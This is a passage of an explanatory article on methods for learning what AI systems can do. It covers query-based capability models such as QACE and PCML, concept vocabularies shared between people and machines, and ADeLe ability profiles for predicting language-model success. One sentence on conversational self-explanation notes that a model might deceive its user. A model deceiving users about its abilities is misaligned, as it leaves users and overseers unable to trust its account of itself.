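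Verma and colleagues prove that the planning problem has a solution exactly when some test can distinguish the two hypotheses. If no test can, the two resulting descriptions make the same predictions, and the method keeps both.

Some tests are uninformative. If nobody has discovered that the robot has to be next to the can, the planner may have it try to pick up the can from across the room, which fails whichever hypothesis about the arm is true. The method then searches for a similar situation in which the command works, and compares the two predicate by predicate to find the missing condition.

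Verma and colleagues tried this on ten problems from planning competitions, hiding the true descriptions from the method. The smallest problem, with five predicates and three commands, took 17 tests. The largest, based on the card game Freecell, had 100 predicates and ten commands, which makes 2,000 questions, but took only 535 tests. One reason is that when a command works in a situation, every predicate that is false in that situation can be ruled out as a requirement at once. The researchers also prove that the method always finishes and that every description it returns is equivalent to the true one. In these experiments, however, a correct description already existed, and the method only had to recover it.

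### Capabilities without names

The cafe robot's commands have names, but the agent that plays the Zelda game has only keystrokes, so a tester can't ask about "defeat Ganon" before finding out that the agent can do it. In 2022, Verma and colleagues extended the method to discover capabilities as well as describe them.

The program gives the agent random tasks and records every screen. It translates each screen into the user's predicates, such as "Ganon is alive" or "Link is next to Ganon", and deletes consecutive repeats. The predicates don't cover which way Link is facing, so a run of screens in which he only turns round becomes one. Each remaining change is a candidate capability. If Ganon is alive in one translated screen and not in the next, the agent may be able to kill Ganon.

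At this stage, each candidate refers to particular objects. The program replaces those objects with placeholders and merges candidates that then have the same form, so walking from cell 5 to cell 6 and walking from cell 8 to cell 9 can become one capability. The descriptions are still incomplete, because the recordings may not show all the conditions. The program fills the gaps with the three-hypothesis method, but since it can't tell the agent to defeat Ganon, it gives the agent a starting screen and a target screen to reach.

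For example, to investigate whether the monster has to be alive beforehand, the program shows the agent a screen with a living Ganon next to Link and, as the target, the same screen without Ganon. The agent reaches the target, which rules out the hypothesis that the monster must already be dead. One finished description is roughly that if the player is in one cell and a living monster is in an adjacent cell, the player can defeat the monster, leaving its cell empty. The method found six capabilities in the Zelda game, which the researchers then used in a user study.

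Each of these capabilities covers only one change in the predicates, so a user who wants to know whether the agent can beat Ganon from the far side of the board has to chain several together.

### What the theorems guarantee

Verma and colleagues prove four results about the 2022 method. The description fits everything in the recordings. It is as specific as the evidence permits, in that any further condition or effect would conflict with something an agent with the same recordings could do. Every capability in the description is achievable. Given an endless supply of random recordings in which every capability has some chance of appearing, the method finds all the capabilities the predicates can express.

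The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The same action in the same situation always has the same result.
- The full state of the world is visible.
- The user's predicates are able to express the true conditions and effects.
- The agent's available actions allow free movement between any two situations that the user's predicates can't tell apart.

The last assumption, which the paper calls "local connectivity", is reasonable for Link, who can face left or right in the same cell and turn from one to the other. It is much less reasonable for the cafe robot. A dry glass and a wet glass on the counter are the same situation in the robot's five predicates, but the robot can't dry a glass. If it drops wet glasses, a description can be right about one glass and wrong about the other.

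The guarantee that every capability is achievable is also limited, because it means only that some sequence of keystrokes produces the described result. This particular agent may not find that sequence, even though being able to find it is what distinguishes a capability from an action.

The experiments give some reason to worry about the difference. Verma and colleagues tested two kinds of agent in four grid-based games, including the Zelda game, one about cooking pasta and one about building a snowman. One kind of agent searched for a route with a standard algorithm, and the other followed a fixed policy. The fixed-policy agent failed many of the tests because they requested sequences of situations that didn't match how it played. Learning a description of it took more tests than for the searching agent in almost all cases, though it answered each one faster. For both kinds, the number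 of tests rose with the size of the grid.

The researchers wrote the fixed policies by hand. The method treats a policy as a black box, so in principle it works equally well on a neural network, but these experiments don't test that. A handwritten policy probably has tidier conditions than a trained one.

### When outcomes depend on chance

The cafe robot breaks the assumption that the same action always has the same result, because its pick-ups fail three times in ten even when all the conditions hold. Verma and colleagues developed QACE (query-based autonomous capability estimation) in 2023 for systems like this. QACE goes back to commands with known names. It first works out the conditions and possible outcomes, then estimates how likely each outcome is.

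A fixed sequence of orders is a poor test for such a robot, because if the battery goes flat during the first order, the rest of the sequence is useless. QACE therefore tests the robot with small sets of rules. For example, one set tells the robot to pick up an item if there is one on the table and its arm is empty, to go to the dishwasher if it is holding an item and isn't there yet, and to put the item in once it is there. A planner that allows for uncertain outcomes produces these rules. It again keeps two copies of the world, and looks for rules that will expose a difference between them whichever outcomes occur.

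Chance also makes failures harder to interpret. Suppose the robot already holds a plate and fails to pick up a can. The command may require an empty arm, or the robot may have been unlucky. QACE repeats each test, five times in the experiments, and a single success shows that the command can work in that situation. If holding the plate made no difference, the probability of five failures in a row would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

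To estimate the probabilities, QACE counts. If it has observed a command *c* in a suitable situation *N*(*c*) times, and outcome *e* followed *N*(*c*, *e*) times, the estimate is

$$\hat{P}(e\mid c)=\frac{N(c,e)}{N(c)}$$

The observations come from tests that QACE has already run. Each command appears in at least two tests per predicate, one for conditions and one for effects. Five predicates and five runs of each test therefore give at least 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 observations of each command. If the robot ends up holding the item in 35 of 50 suitable attempts, the estimated success rate is 70%. An estimate from 50 attempts is typically off by about six percentage points, so a true success rate of 70% could easily be estimated as 64% or 76%. Four times as many attempts would halve the typical error.

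Verma and colleagues prove that QACE's conditions and outcomes are sound and complete if the predicates are exactly the ones the true description needs. They also prove that the probabilities approach the true ones as the number of runs grows, but only if there is some situation in which a command's outcomes all look different from one another. If a robot only ever wiped tables that were already clean, for example, a successful wipe would look the same as no change.

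### How well QACE did

The researchers tested QACE on five simulated agents:

| Agent | Predicates | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Cafe robot | 5 | 4 |
| Warehouse robot that stacks boxes | 8 | 4 |
| Driving agent that can get a flat tyre | 4 | 2 |
| First responder to fires and injuries | 13 | 10 |
| Elevator controller | 12 | 10 |

In all five cases, the variational distance δ, the average gap between true and described probabilities, ended up close to zero. QACE learned from a single small problem per agent, with no more than seven objects, and the descriptions remained accurate on problems with twice as many. They carried over to the larger problems because they refer to "an item" and "a location" rather than a particular can on a particular table.

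The researchers compared QACE with GLIB, a method that sends an agent after goals far from its starting point and learns from what happens on the way. The comparison covered every agent except the cafe robot, whose software didn't work with GLIB. QACE needed at most 4% of the samples that one version of GLIB needed to reach its best accuracy. That version tended to get stuck after learning something wrong, because it kept generating and following the same plan. The other version, which tries to generalise over objects, reached the four-hour time limit on the more complex agents after processing only a few samples.

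GLIB's descriptions have a different form, so the researchers couldn't calculate δ for them. Instead, they drew one outcome at random from each description and counted how often it differed from what the agent did. Even a perfect description has a high error rate by this measure. For the cafe robot's pick-up, two independent draws from probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 agree 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the time, so a perfect description would score 0.46. The scores are meaningful only when compared with the true description's score.

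GLIB was slightly better on the warehouse robot, but it isn't clear why. Verma and colleagues attribute GLIB's advantage to the robot having just two capabilities, one of which always has the same result. However, they list four capabilities for that robot: stacking, unstacking, picking up and placing. Their explanation fits the driving agent instead, which can only move and change a tyre, and whose tyre changes always succeed.

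The near-zero distances are good evidence that QACE works when its assumptions hold, but these agents were favourable cases. Apart from the cafe robot, they were planning programs based on competition problems, which come with suitable predicates. The cafe robot's predicates came from its own planning software. None of the five experiments used predicates that an ordinary user had chosen.

### Systems that run on language models

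By 2023 the group could discover unnamed capabilities in worlds without chance, and could handle chance if the capabilities had names. Verma, Karia and colleagues (2023) identified the remaining gap, discovering unnamed capabilities in worlds with chance, in *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity*. Bramblett and colleagues closed it in December 2025 with a method called probabilistic capability model learning (PCML), which they tested on systems that use language models to decide what to do.

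PCML defines a capability by an intent, a result the system can try to bring about, such as "the green block is on the yellow block". It first makes random moves in the simulator and records which predicates change. Each change becomes a possible intent, both for the objects involved and for others of the same type. PCML then gives the system an intent, lets it try, and records the resulting situation.

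The three-hypothesis method assumes that the conditions form a single list joined by "and". PCML also allows "or", which the cleaning robot in the opening example needed, so it can't decide on the predicates one at a time. It groups the situations it has tried by the outcomes that followed, and keeps two complete descriptions, one pessimistic and one optimistic. The pessimistic description applies a group's outcomes only to situations that PCML has already tried. The optimistic one applies them to every situation except those in another group.

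Suppose the cafe robot has picked up cans at the counter with a charged battery and failed there with a flat one. Nobody has tried table four. Under the pessimistic description, nothing is known to work there, while the optimistic one allows pick-ups. This disagreement shows where to test next. Every description that fits the data lies somewhere between these two, so once they agree, only one description is left. That description is true if the predicates can express the truth and the tests have produced every possible outcome at least once. If a glass shatters very rarely and never did during testing, the two descriptions can agree and both be incomplete.

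PCML looks for tests with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique familiar from programs that play board games. It builds a tree of possible sequences of intents and spends most of its effort on promising branches. At each situation *s*, it follows the capability *c* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,c)+\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,c)}}$$

Here *Q* is the estimated disagreement that *c* will lead to, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the situation, *N*(*s*, *c*) is the number of times the search has tried *c* there, and κ is a constant, set to √2. The square root term gives a bonus to options that the search has tried less often. For example, after 100 visits, an option with an estimate of 0.6 and 50 tries scores 0.6 + 0.43 = 1.03. An option with an estimate of 0.3 and 10 tries scores 0.3 + 0.96 = 1.26, so the search tries that one next. The search uses only the two descriptions, so it takes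 nothing but computing time. The real system then runs the chosen test 25 times.

Some of the findings would be hard to guess:

| System | Intent | What the tests showed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini moving through a small grid | Reach the north-west quarter | Succeeds 10% of the time; picks up a key it doesn't need and opens a door unnecessarily |
| The same system | Get the blue key in the south-west quarter | Succeeds 80% of the time from the north-west; fails when it starts near the key |
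| Robot arm controlled by Llama-3.1-8B, in simulation | Put the green block on the yellow block | Succeeds about 6% of the time; picks up the entire tower 40% of the time |
| Classical planning program | Put down block A | Always puts it on block C if C is clear, and otherwise on block B |

A user who saw the grid system fetch the key from across the map would naturally assume that it could also fetch it from close by. The description corrects that assumption. The robot arm did poorly because its vision system often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when they are close together, a problem an engineer could address. Both language models are small and outdated, so the percentages don't show how current systems would perform, but the method doesn't depend on which model makes the decisions.

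To measure accuracy, Bramblett and colleagues had to replace the true probabilities in the variational distance, since nobody knows them for a system like GPT-4.1-mini. They ran each system through a thousand episodes of 10 to 30 capabilities, generated matching episodes from the description, and compared the frequencies:

$$\mathrm{VD}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(s,c,s')\in T}\left|\frac{N_{\text{system}}(s,c,s')}{N_{\text{system}}(s,c)}-\frac{N_{\text{description}}(s,c,s')}{N_{\text{description}}(s,c)}\right|$$

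*T* contains every transition that occurred in either set of episodes. If the system stacked the blocks in 6 of 100 attempts, and they were stacked in 10 of 100 attempts under the description, that transition adds a gap of 0.04.

PCML's distance was about 60% lower than that of random testing for the grid system, and about 20% lower for the robot arm. It was also 60% lower for an agent that had learned to play the cooking game *Overcooked* by reinforcement learning, a kind of trained policy that the 2022 experiments did not test. In a simple world of blocks, random testing needed 19 times as many attempts to become as accurate as PCML. The advantage was smallest for the robot arm, which behaved most erratically, because so many different things can happen after each instruction that even a well-chosen test reveals little. PCML also did better at first on a block-stacking system controlled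 by the vision model Phi-4, but its accuracy then levelled off.

The researchers compared the method only with random testing, which is a low bar. They also excluded all rules under which the system fails to achieve its intent, and all capabilities that it never managed. The distances therefore don't measure how well a description identifies the situations in which the system always fails, which users need to know.

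PCML returns the pessimistic description because it is safer, but that description covers only situations the program has tried. A cafe owner who finds no rule for table four can't tell whether the robot is unable to pick things up there or the program hasn't tested it. Labeling untested situations would solve this, and the program can already identify them because they are the ones where its two descriptions differ.

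### What the tests cost

All these experiments took place in simulators. PCML needs a simulator that can reset the world and return to any earlier situation, which is easy in a video game but laborious in a real cafe. Verma and colleagues argue that developers already use simulators to build their systems and could give outsiders access to one without revealing the software itself. It seems reasonable for a regulator to demand this access from a robot manufacturer, but an individual user probably couldn't get it. Any gaps in the simulator also carry over to the description, as they do to a robot's own forecasts.

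Without a simulator, the tests have to take place in the real world. Fifty attempts at the cafe robot's pick-up would drain its battery about ten times. That is inconvenient, but the same number of attempts with a car on a public road could be dangerous. Verma and colleagues leave open the question of when it is safe to test a system directly.

The running time is also substantial. Bramblett and colleagues allowed up to two days per system, and PCML stops early only after 20 tests in a row, or 500 runs at 25 per test, yield no new information. If a large language model makes every decision in those runs, each decision also costs money.

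A person also has to write or train the program that evaluates each predicate. *SkillWrapper* (2025) describes a method that invents predicates when the existing ones don't fit the data, but the method assumes that skills have predictable results and that the whole situation is visible.

The most serious limit is the size of the world. A cafe with three places and four items has 1,134 possible situations, counting the robot's position and the state of its battery, if each item is either at one of the places or in the robot's arm, which holds at most one. With 20 items, there are about 160 billion. QACE is unaffected by most of this growth because it learns one rule for all items and places. Bramblett and colleagues tried to generalise in the same way, but the resulting descriptions were inaccurate. The grid system could pick up the key from some quarters and not from others, even though the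 quarters were connected in the same way, so no general rule about quarters was correct. A description of such a system has to list particular places and objects, and the tests have to cover them one by one.

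## What if the user's words cannot express the conditions?

The methods that test a system from outside start from a list of predicates. If an important condition is missing from the list, the description can't include it.

Suppose the cafe's staff have no word for "charged", so the tester works with the other four predicates. The pick-up still works 70% of the time when the battery has charge and never when it is flat. If the battery had charge in 80% of the tests, the robot succeeded in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of them, and the description gives 56% as the chance of success. In a second cafe, where the battery has charge only 30% of the time, the same robot will succeed in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of attempts. (The 70% comes from Verma and colleagues' robot, but the 80% and 30% are made up.) The description includes the battery's condition only as part of the chance of success, so the 56% partly reflects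 how often the testers plugged the robot in.

The description also misleads waiters about what to do after a failure. It has no word for charge, so it combines a battery going flat and nothing happening into a single outcome, a 44% chance that nothing changes. A waiter who believes this will keep repeating the order, because with a 56% chance on every attempt, the order would almost certainly succeed eventually. But in the first cafe, even endless repetition works in only 0.8 × 7/9, or about 62%, of cases. After one failure there, the battery still has charge only 18% of the time, so the second attempt has about a 13% chance of success.

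### What QACE's guarantees cover

Verma and colleagues proved guarantees for QACE's completeness and its probabilities, but both require exactly the right predicates, so neither applies to the cafe example, where there is no word for "charged".

The soundness guarantee has weaker requirements, since it holds even if the user has only some of the necessary predicates. The four-predicate description therefore counts as sound, although it allows pick-ups with a dead battery. The proof shows that each condition QACE includes is necessary, such as the arm being empty, but not that the listed conditions are enough. This makes the guarantee easier to misread, because a buyer might wrongly take "sound" to mean that the order can succeed whenever the listed conditions hold.

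Even the proof about single conditions assumes that the battery doesn't go flat between tests. A simulator lets the tester restore the battery along with everything else, but in a real cafe the tester would have to know that the battery matters.

Verma and colleagues take the predicates as given, but suggest building a shared vocabulary either by acquiring concepts from users or by teaching users the concepts through demonstrations and training.

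### Concepts from the user

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) lets users define a concept by example. The user supplies situations where the concept is present and others where it is absent, and a classifier learns to tell them apart. When a user asks why the system didn't follow some other plan, the system uses these concepts to state a condition that the other plan would have violated.

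The search for that condition can also detect that the user's vocabulary lacks a needed concept. The program first lists every concept that was absent when the action failed, since any of them might be the unmet condition. It then tries the action in similar situations and removes any concept that was absent when the action worked, because that concept can't be necessary. If no concepts remain on the list, the vocabulary can't explain the failure.

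For example, the robot fails to pick up a can at the counter with an empty arm and a flat battery. The absent concepts include "the robot is at table four" and "the robot is holding an item". One successful pick-up at the counter with an empty arm rules out both as conditions. If the list has no other absent concepts, the staff know that they lack a word for a condition, but not which word. Before concluding this, they should repeat the failed order from exactly the same starting point, because this robot also fails three times in ten when all its conditions hold. The games in the paper had no such randomness.

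Classifier errors can also empty the list. This happened to Sreedharan and colleagues with some of their less accurate classifiers, so their final version removes a concept only when its probability of being the condition falls below 1%. It is harder to notice when a concept that is not the condition stays on the list. If the staff charge the robot only during opening hours, "the lights are on" may survive every test, and the system will wrongly give darkness as the reason the robot fails when its battery is flat.

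The method found the correct explanation in every test on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and variants of the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*. Thirteen students played *Sokoban* and then named concepts they thought relevant, 25 for one variant and 38 for the other. But the researchers wrote scripts to find examples of each concept, including around 200 positive ones. Few waiters would label that many scenes for one word. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest building a shared collection of concepts for each field, and a manufacturer could supply "charged" once for all its customers. To find concepts that nobody thought of, the researchers suggest highlighting the parts of a scene that influence the system and asking the user to describe them.

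Naming a violated condition helps people much more than only highlighting the relevant areas, at least when they already know the word for it. In one experiment, 48 students studied five concepts and took a quiz on them, then played a version of *Sokoban* in which a switch had to be on before they could push the box. When they made a mistake, one group learned which condition they had violated, and the other saw a heat map of the areas an AI player would focus on. The first group finished in 44 seconds on average and the second in 134, although the highlighted areas included the switch.

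### Teaching people the machine's concepts

Sometimes the system depends on a pattern that no user has a word for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach such patterns to four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The patterns came from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

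The researchers represented a concept as a direction *v* in the network's activations. When AlphaZero considers a move, it compares possible continuations. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the activations *t* moves into the continuation it prefers, and *z*ₜ⁻ those at the same point in a worse one. The method looks for a direction with few non-zero entries that satisfies

$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every } t\le T$$

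where *T* is the length of the continuation. The preferred plan then has at least as much of the concept as the worse plan at every step. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Most directions found this way are useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero lacked it but could learn it from examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's.

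Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters raised their score from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts and got worse on two. No grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero positions for comparison, so some of the improvement may come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it. They did run this comparison on the weaker versions of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions.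 This is good evidence that the examples have something specific in common, but the grandmasters' results are only a proof of concept.

The grandmasters never received names or verbal explanations for the concepts. The researchers found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying, and their best attempt for one was "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would not help anyone choose a move. So people can sometimes learn from examples what a sentence can't teach them. If the cafe robot drops certain glasses and no word fits them, a waiter might learn to recognise them from photographs of glasses it dropped and glasses it held. But learning this way can take a lot of effort, as even world champions still missed half the chess puzzles.

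### Coining new words

Photographs alone don't give the staff a name for the glasses. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for machine concepts. They argue that a successful word is general enough to be used often but specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, for example, would hardly ever apply. A new word also reminds people that a machine's idea of, say, a good answer may differ from theirs.

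Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. To capture what the small model Gemma rates as "good", they had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word on the best and worst. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good", but refused to give one when asked for a recipe that was extremely "not good". On average, Gemma scored the "good" answers 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" answers 3.2, so the word captured its ratings only roughly. A user could still learn something from the refusal, because the answers that Gemma scored lowest were often refusals.

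In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues measured how much is lost when familiar words replace a coined one. They trained Gemma on new words for seven kinds of answer, such as short or flattering ones, and asked it to explain each word in English. They then replaced the word in the prompt with Gemma's explanation. The table shows how far each version moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples.

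| Wording in the prompt | Average share of the change |
|---|---|
| The coined word | 92% |
| A long explanation | 83% |
| The best single synonym | 39% |
| The first synonym Gemma gave | 25% |

On average, a long explanation therefore worked nearly as well as a coined word, but this was not true for every word. For answers that overuse "like", the coined word produced the full effect and the explanation produced only 32% of it. People could already describe all seven kinds of answer, so explaining a concept like AlphaZero's might lose much more.

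The test measures how an explanation affects the model, which may have little to do with whether a person understands the explanation. One of Gemma's synonyms for its "single-sentence" word was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also made a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, much briefer. No user would guess that meaning, so a description made of such words could be accurate by this test and still be useless to a waiter.

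### Teaching through conversation

If the system can hold a conversation, a waiter who doesn't understand a word can ask what it means. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models act as teachers. Under this approach, a model estimates what the user knows over several exchanges and uses that estimate to help the user understand the model. In the paper's imagined example, a chess program detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It introduces a new word for one of its own ideas and sets puzzles just beyond the player's ability.

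This proposal has not yet been tested experimentally. Kim and colleagues concede that a conversation may leave out important behaviour, and that other methods may suit high-stakes uses better, especially if the model might deceive its user. Evaluation is also difficult because the explanation depends on each user's replies. Kim and colleagues suggest ending the conversation with a written summary that people can check and share. A regulator would need that summary because it can't approve a product based on a private conversation.

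A model that teaches users about its abilities also has to know what they are. Blandfort and Pawar found that language models were poor at describing their own behaviour, so such a model would need test results to teach from. Conversation could still reveal that a particular waiter thinks "has charge" means a full battery, which a fixed document does badly.

### Agents that invent predicates

Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, describe an agent that extends its own vocabulary. A language model proposes new predicates and actions, and the agent uses them to make plans and tries the plans out. It keeps a proposal σ if the following score is above zero and the successes are reliable:

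$$V(\sigma)=q\sum_{g}\left[p(g\mid\text{with }\sigma)-p(g\mid\text{without }\sigma)\right]-\lambda c$$

Here *q* is the estimated probability that the proposal is valid, and *p* is the success rate for a goal *g* that the agent can't yet achieve. In the last term, *c* is the penalty for storing another concept, and λ is its weight.

Suppose the goal is to fetch a can when the battery is flat. Without the word "charged", the robot plans to pick up the can immediately, which never works. With it, the robot can plan to recharge first, and then succeeds 70% of the time. If *q* is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.1, the score is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.53, so the robot keeps the word. "The lights are on" doesn't help the robot achieve anything, so that proposal scores −0.1.

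In a planning task, this agent built a vocabulary that was smaller than those of rival methods and worked better on new tasks. Without the score, the advantage disappeared. But the score rewards only predicates that help the agent plan, and these can be meaningless to a waiter. A language model will usually give its predicates English names, which are convenient but can mislead, so someone still has to check that a predicate called "charged" is true when the battery has charge.

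### Familiar words or accurate ones

More detail doesn't always make a description more useful. Dai and colleagues also asked 70 people to work out the rules linking the temperature, colour and weight of some flasks, and let them choose coarse, medium or fine readings. Choosing medium readings more often was correlated with achieving more goals (0.24), and choosing fine readings more often with achieving fewer (−0.29). But the fine readings were noisier by design, and the choice of readings may not have caused the difference.

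One compromise is to use a familiar word and add probabilities to cover the conditions it leaves out. Suppose the robot drops 20 glasses in every 100, for reasons that combine wetness, shape and glare, and that 25 of the 100 glasses are wet, including 15 of the ones it drops. The description could then be "picks up 93% of dry glasses and 40% of wet ones". Any waiter can use that, and it is much more informative than a single figure of 80%. But it treats the effects of shape and glare as chance, as happened with the battery earlier, so the figures may be wrong for a cafe that buys different glasses.

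Researchers disagree about how often such compromises will be necessary. Some think existing words are enough, because people can combine them to describe any new idea. Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for coining words, accept that this may be possible but say long descriptions are too cumbersome, as if people had to define a house every time they mentioned one. Others expect machines' concepts to converge on human ones as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap will widen as machines gain superhuman abilities. Their argument assumes that humans and machines have different concepts, so it won't persuade someone who doubts that.

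Chess offers some evidence for both sides. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human concepts from the program's network, even though it was trained without human games. But Schut and colleagues found that in one late layer of the network, the activations from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 for human games. This count doesn't measure how much the extra directions matter for play.

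For an ordinary product, the choice of predicates matters more than the dispute. Waiters know what a charged battery is, but the 56% figure was misleading because the tester's list did not include that term.

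## Can test scores be turned into statements about new tasks?

A tester can list the few predicates that matter to a cafe robot's work, but not all those that matter to a general language model, because people use it for everything from tax law to birthday poems. Such a model usually comes with test scores, though, and a user might hope to predict from them how it will do on a task outside the tests.

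A model's average test score is little help in predicting whether it will succeed at a new task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Used as a forecast for single problems, that score assigns the same probability of success to the easiest and the hardest, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. It is also a poor predictor of performance on other sets of mathematics problems, because it depends on the mix of questions as much as on the model.

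The name of a test can mislead too. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is meant to measure logical reasoning, but many of its questions also require specialist knowledge. A model's low score might therefore reflect weak reasoning or missing knowledge.

### How ADeLe builds an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), rates the questions before it rates the model, using 18 scales. Eleven cover kinds of thinking, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person.

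Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 (which also includes everything harder). In a well-known psychology test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally isn't looking, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest this question might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l*−1) can answer a question at level *l*, or one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 roughly match elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study.

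GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, producing 289,944 ratings. For each rating, it received the question and a definition of every level with examples. It then reasoned step by step and gave a number. As a check, five people rated a sample of 900 questions, three people per question, and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, on an index where researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. All five people helped write the paper, so people new to the scales might agree less.

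The model under test then answers all the questions, and ADeLe fits a curve of success against demand for each scale. Most questions demand several things at once. If a model fails a question that needs level 3 science and level 5 logic, the failure says little about its science. ADeLe therefore uses a question for the science curve only if none of its other demands is higher. For knowledge of the natural sciences, 3,785 questions pass this filter. The curve has the form

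$$p(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(a-d)}}$$

where *p* is the chance of success at demand level *d*, and *k* is the steepness of the curve. The ability score is *a*, the level at which the model has a 50% chance. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences. If *k* is 1, for simplicity, its chance of success is 91% at level 2, 79% at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5. A score of 4.3 therefore doesn't mean that the model can answer everything up to level 4.3. It gets about half the questions right at a level slightly above undergraduate study.

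The ability score doesn't depend on how many hard questions a test includes. Llama answered 62% of the 3,785 science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 level 5 questions five hundred times would bring this average below 40%. The success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the ability score of 4.3.

The 18 scores make up the model's ability profile. In the 15 models the researchers tested, knowledge scores depended mostly on the model's size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logic, calculation, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested that last ability.

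### From a profile to a forecast

Zhou and colleagues illustrate how to use a profile with a model whose four abilities are at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail because its second ability is two levels below what the task demands, and the same shortfall would explain the failure.

It is harder to turn the comparison into a probability. With *k* = 1, the curve gives a chance of 73% for the first ability, 12% for the second, 95% for the third and 88% for the fourth. In the supplement to the version of the paper in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) combine such figures with a kind of average. One option is the geometric mean:

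$$(0.73\times0.12\times0.95\times0.88)^{1/4}\approx0.52$$

So the formula gives the task about a 50% chance of success, although a person reading the profile would expect failure. The problem gets worse with the full set of 19 figures, one for each of the 18 demands and one for lucky guesses. If 18 of them were 0.9 and one was 0.12, the result would be 81%. An average lets strong abilities make up for a missing one, but good logic can't replace a fact that the model never learned. The formula still ranks questions fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81 for GPT-4o, but its calibration error is 0.24.

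Zhou and colleagues make their main forecasts with a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees. It learns from a model's past results which combinations of demands lead to failure, so it can predict failure when just one demand is unmet. Training takes about four seconds on a laptop processor. They compared the forest with two programs that work from the text of the questions: a small language model trained for about 300 hours on a graphics processor, and a random forest that averages numerical representations of the words' meanings. The table gives the AUROC for three of the 15 models.

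| Model | Questions | ADeLe ratings | Trained language model | Word averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | New questions, familiar tasks | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | Unfamiliar tasks | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | New questions, familiar tasks | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Unfamiliar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
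| Llama 3.1 405B | Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| o1 | New questions, familiar tasks | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| o1 | Unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| o1 | Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

ADeLe's advantage is in unfamiliar cases, which are the ones a user cares about. A program that learns from wording can pick up accidental features of one benchmark that may predict the opposite result on another, which would explain scores below 0.5. ADeLe's forecasts also stay better calibrated on unfamiliar benchmarks, with an average calibration error of 0.04 across the 15 models, compared with 0.12 for the trained language model.

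These results have become known as "88% accuracy". Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* uses that figure for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and a later Microsoft article, *ADeLe*, repeats it and applies it to new tasks. The number seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is different from accuracy, the share of forecasts that turn out right. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be 71% accurate. The AUROC of 0.88 is also for new questions from familiar tasks, and it falls to 0.83 for unfamiliar benchmarks.

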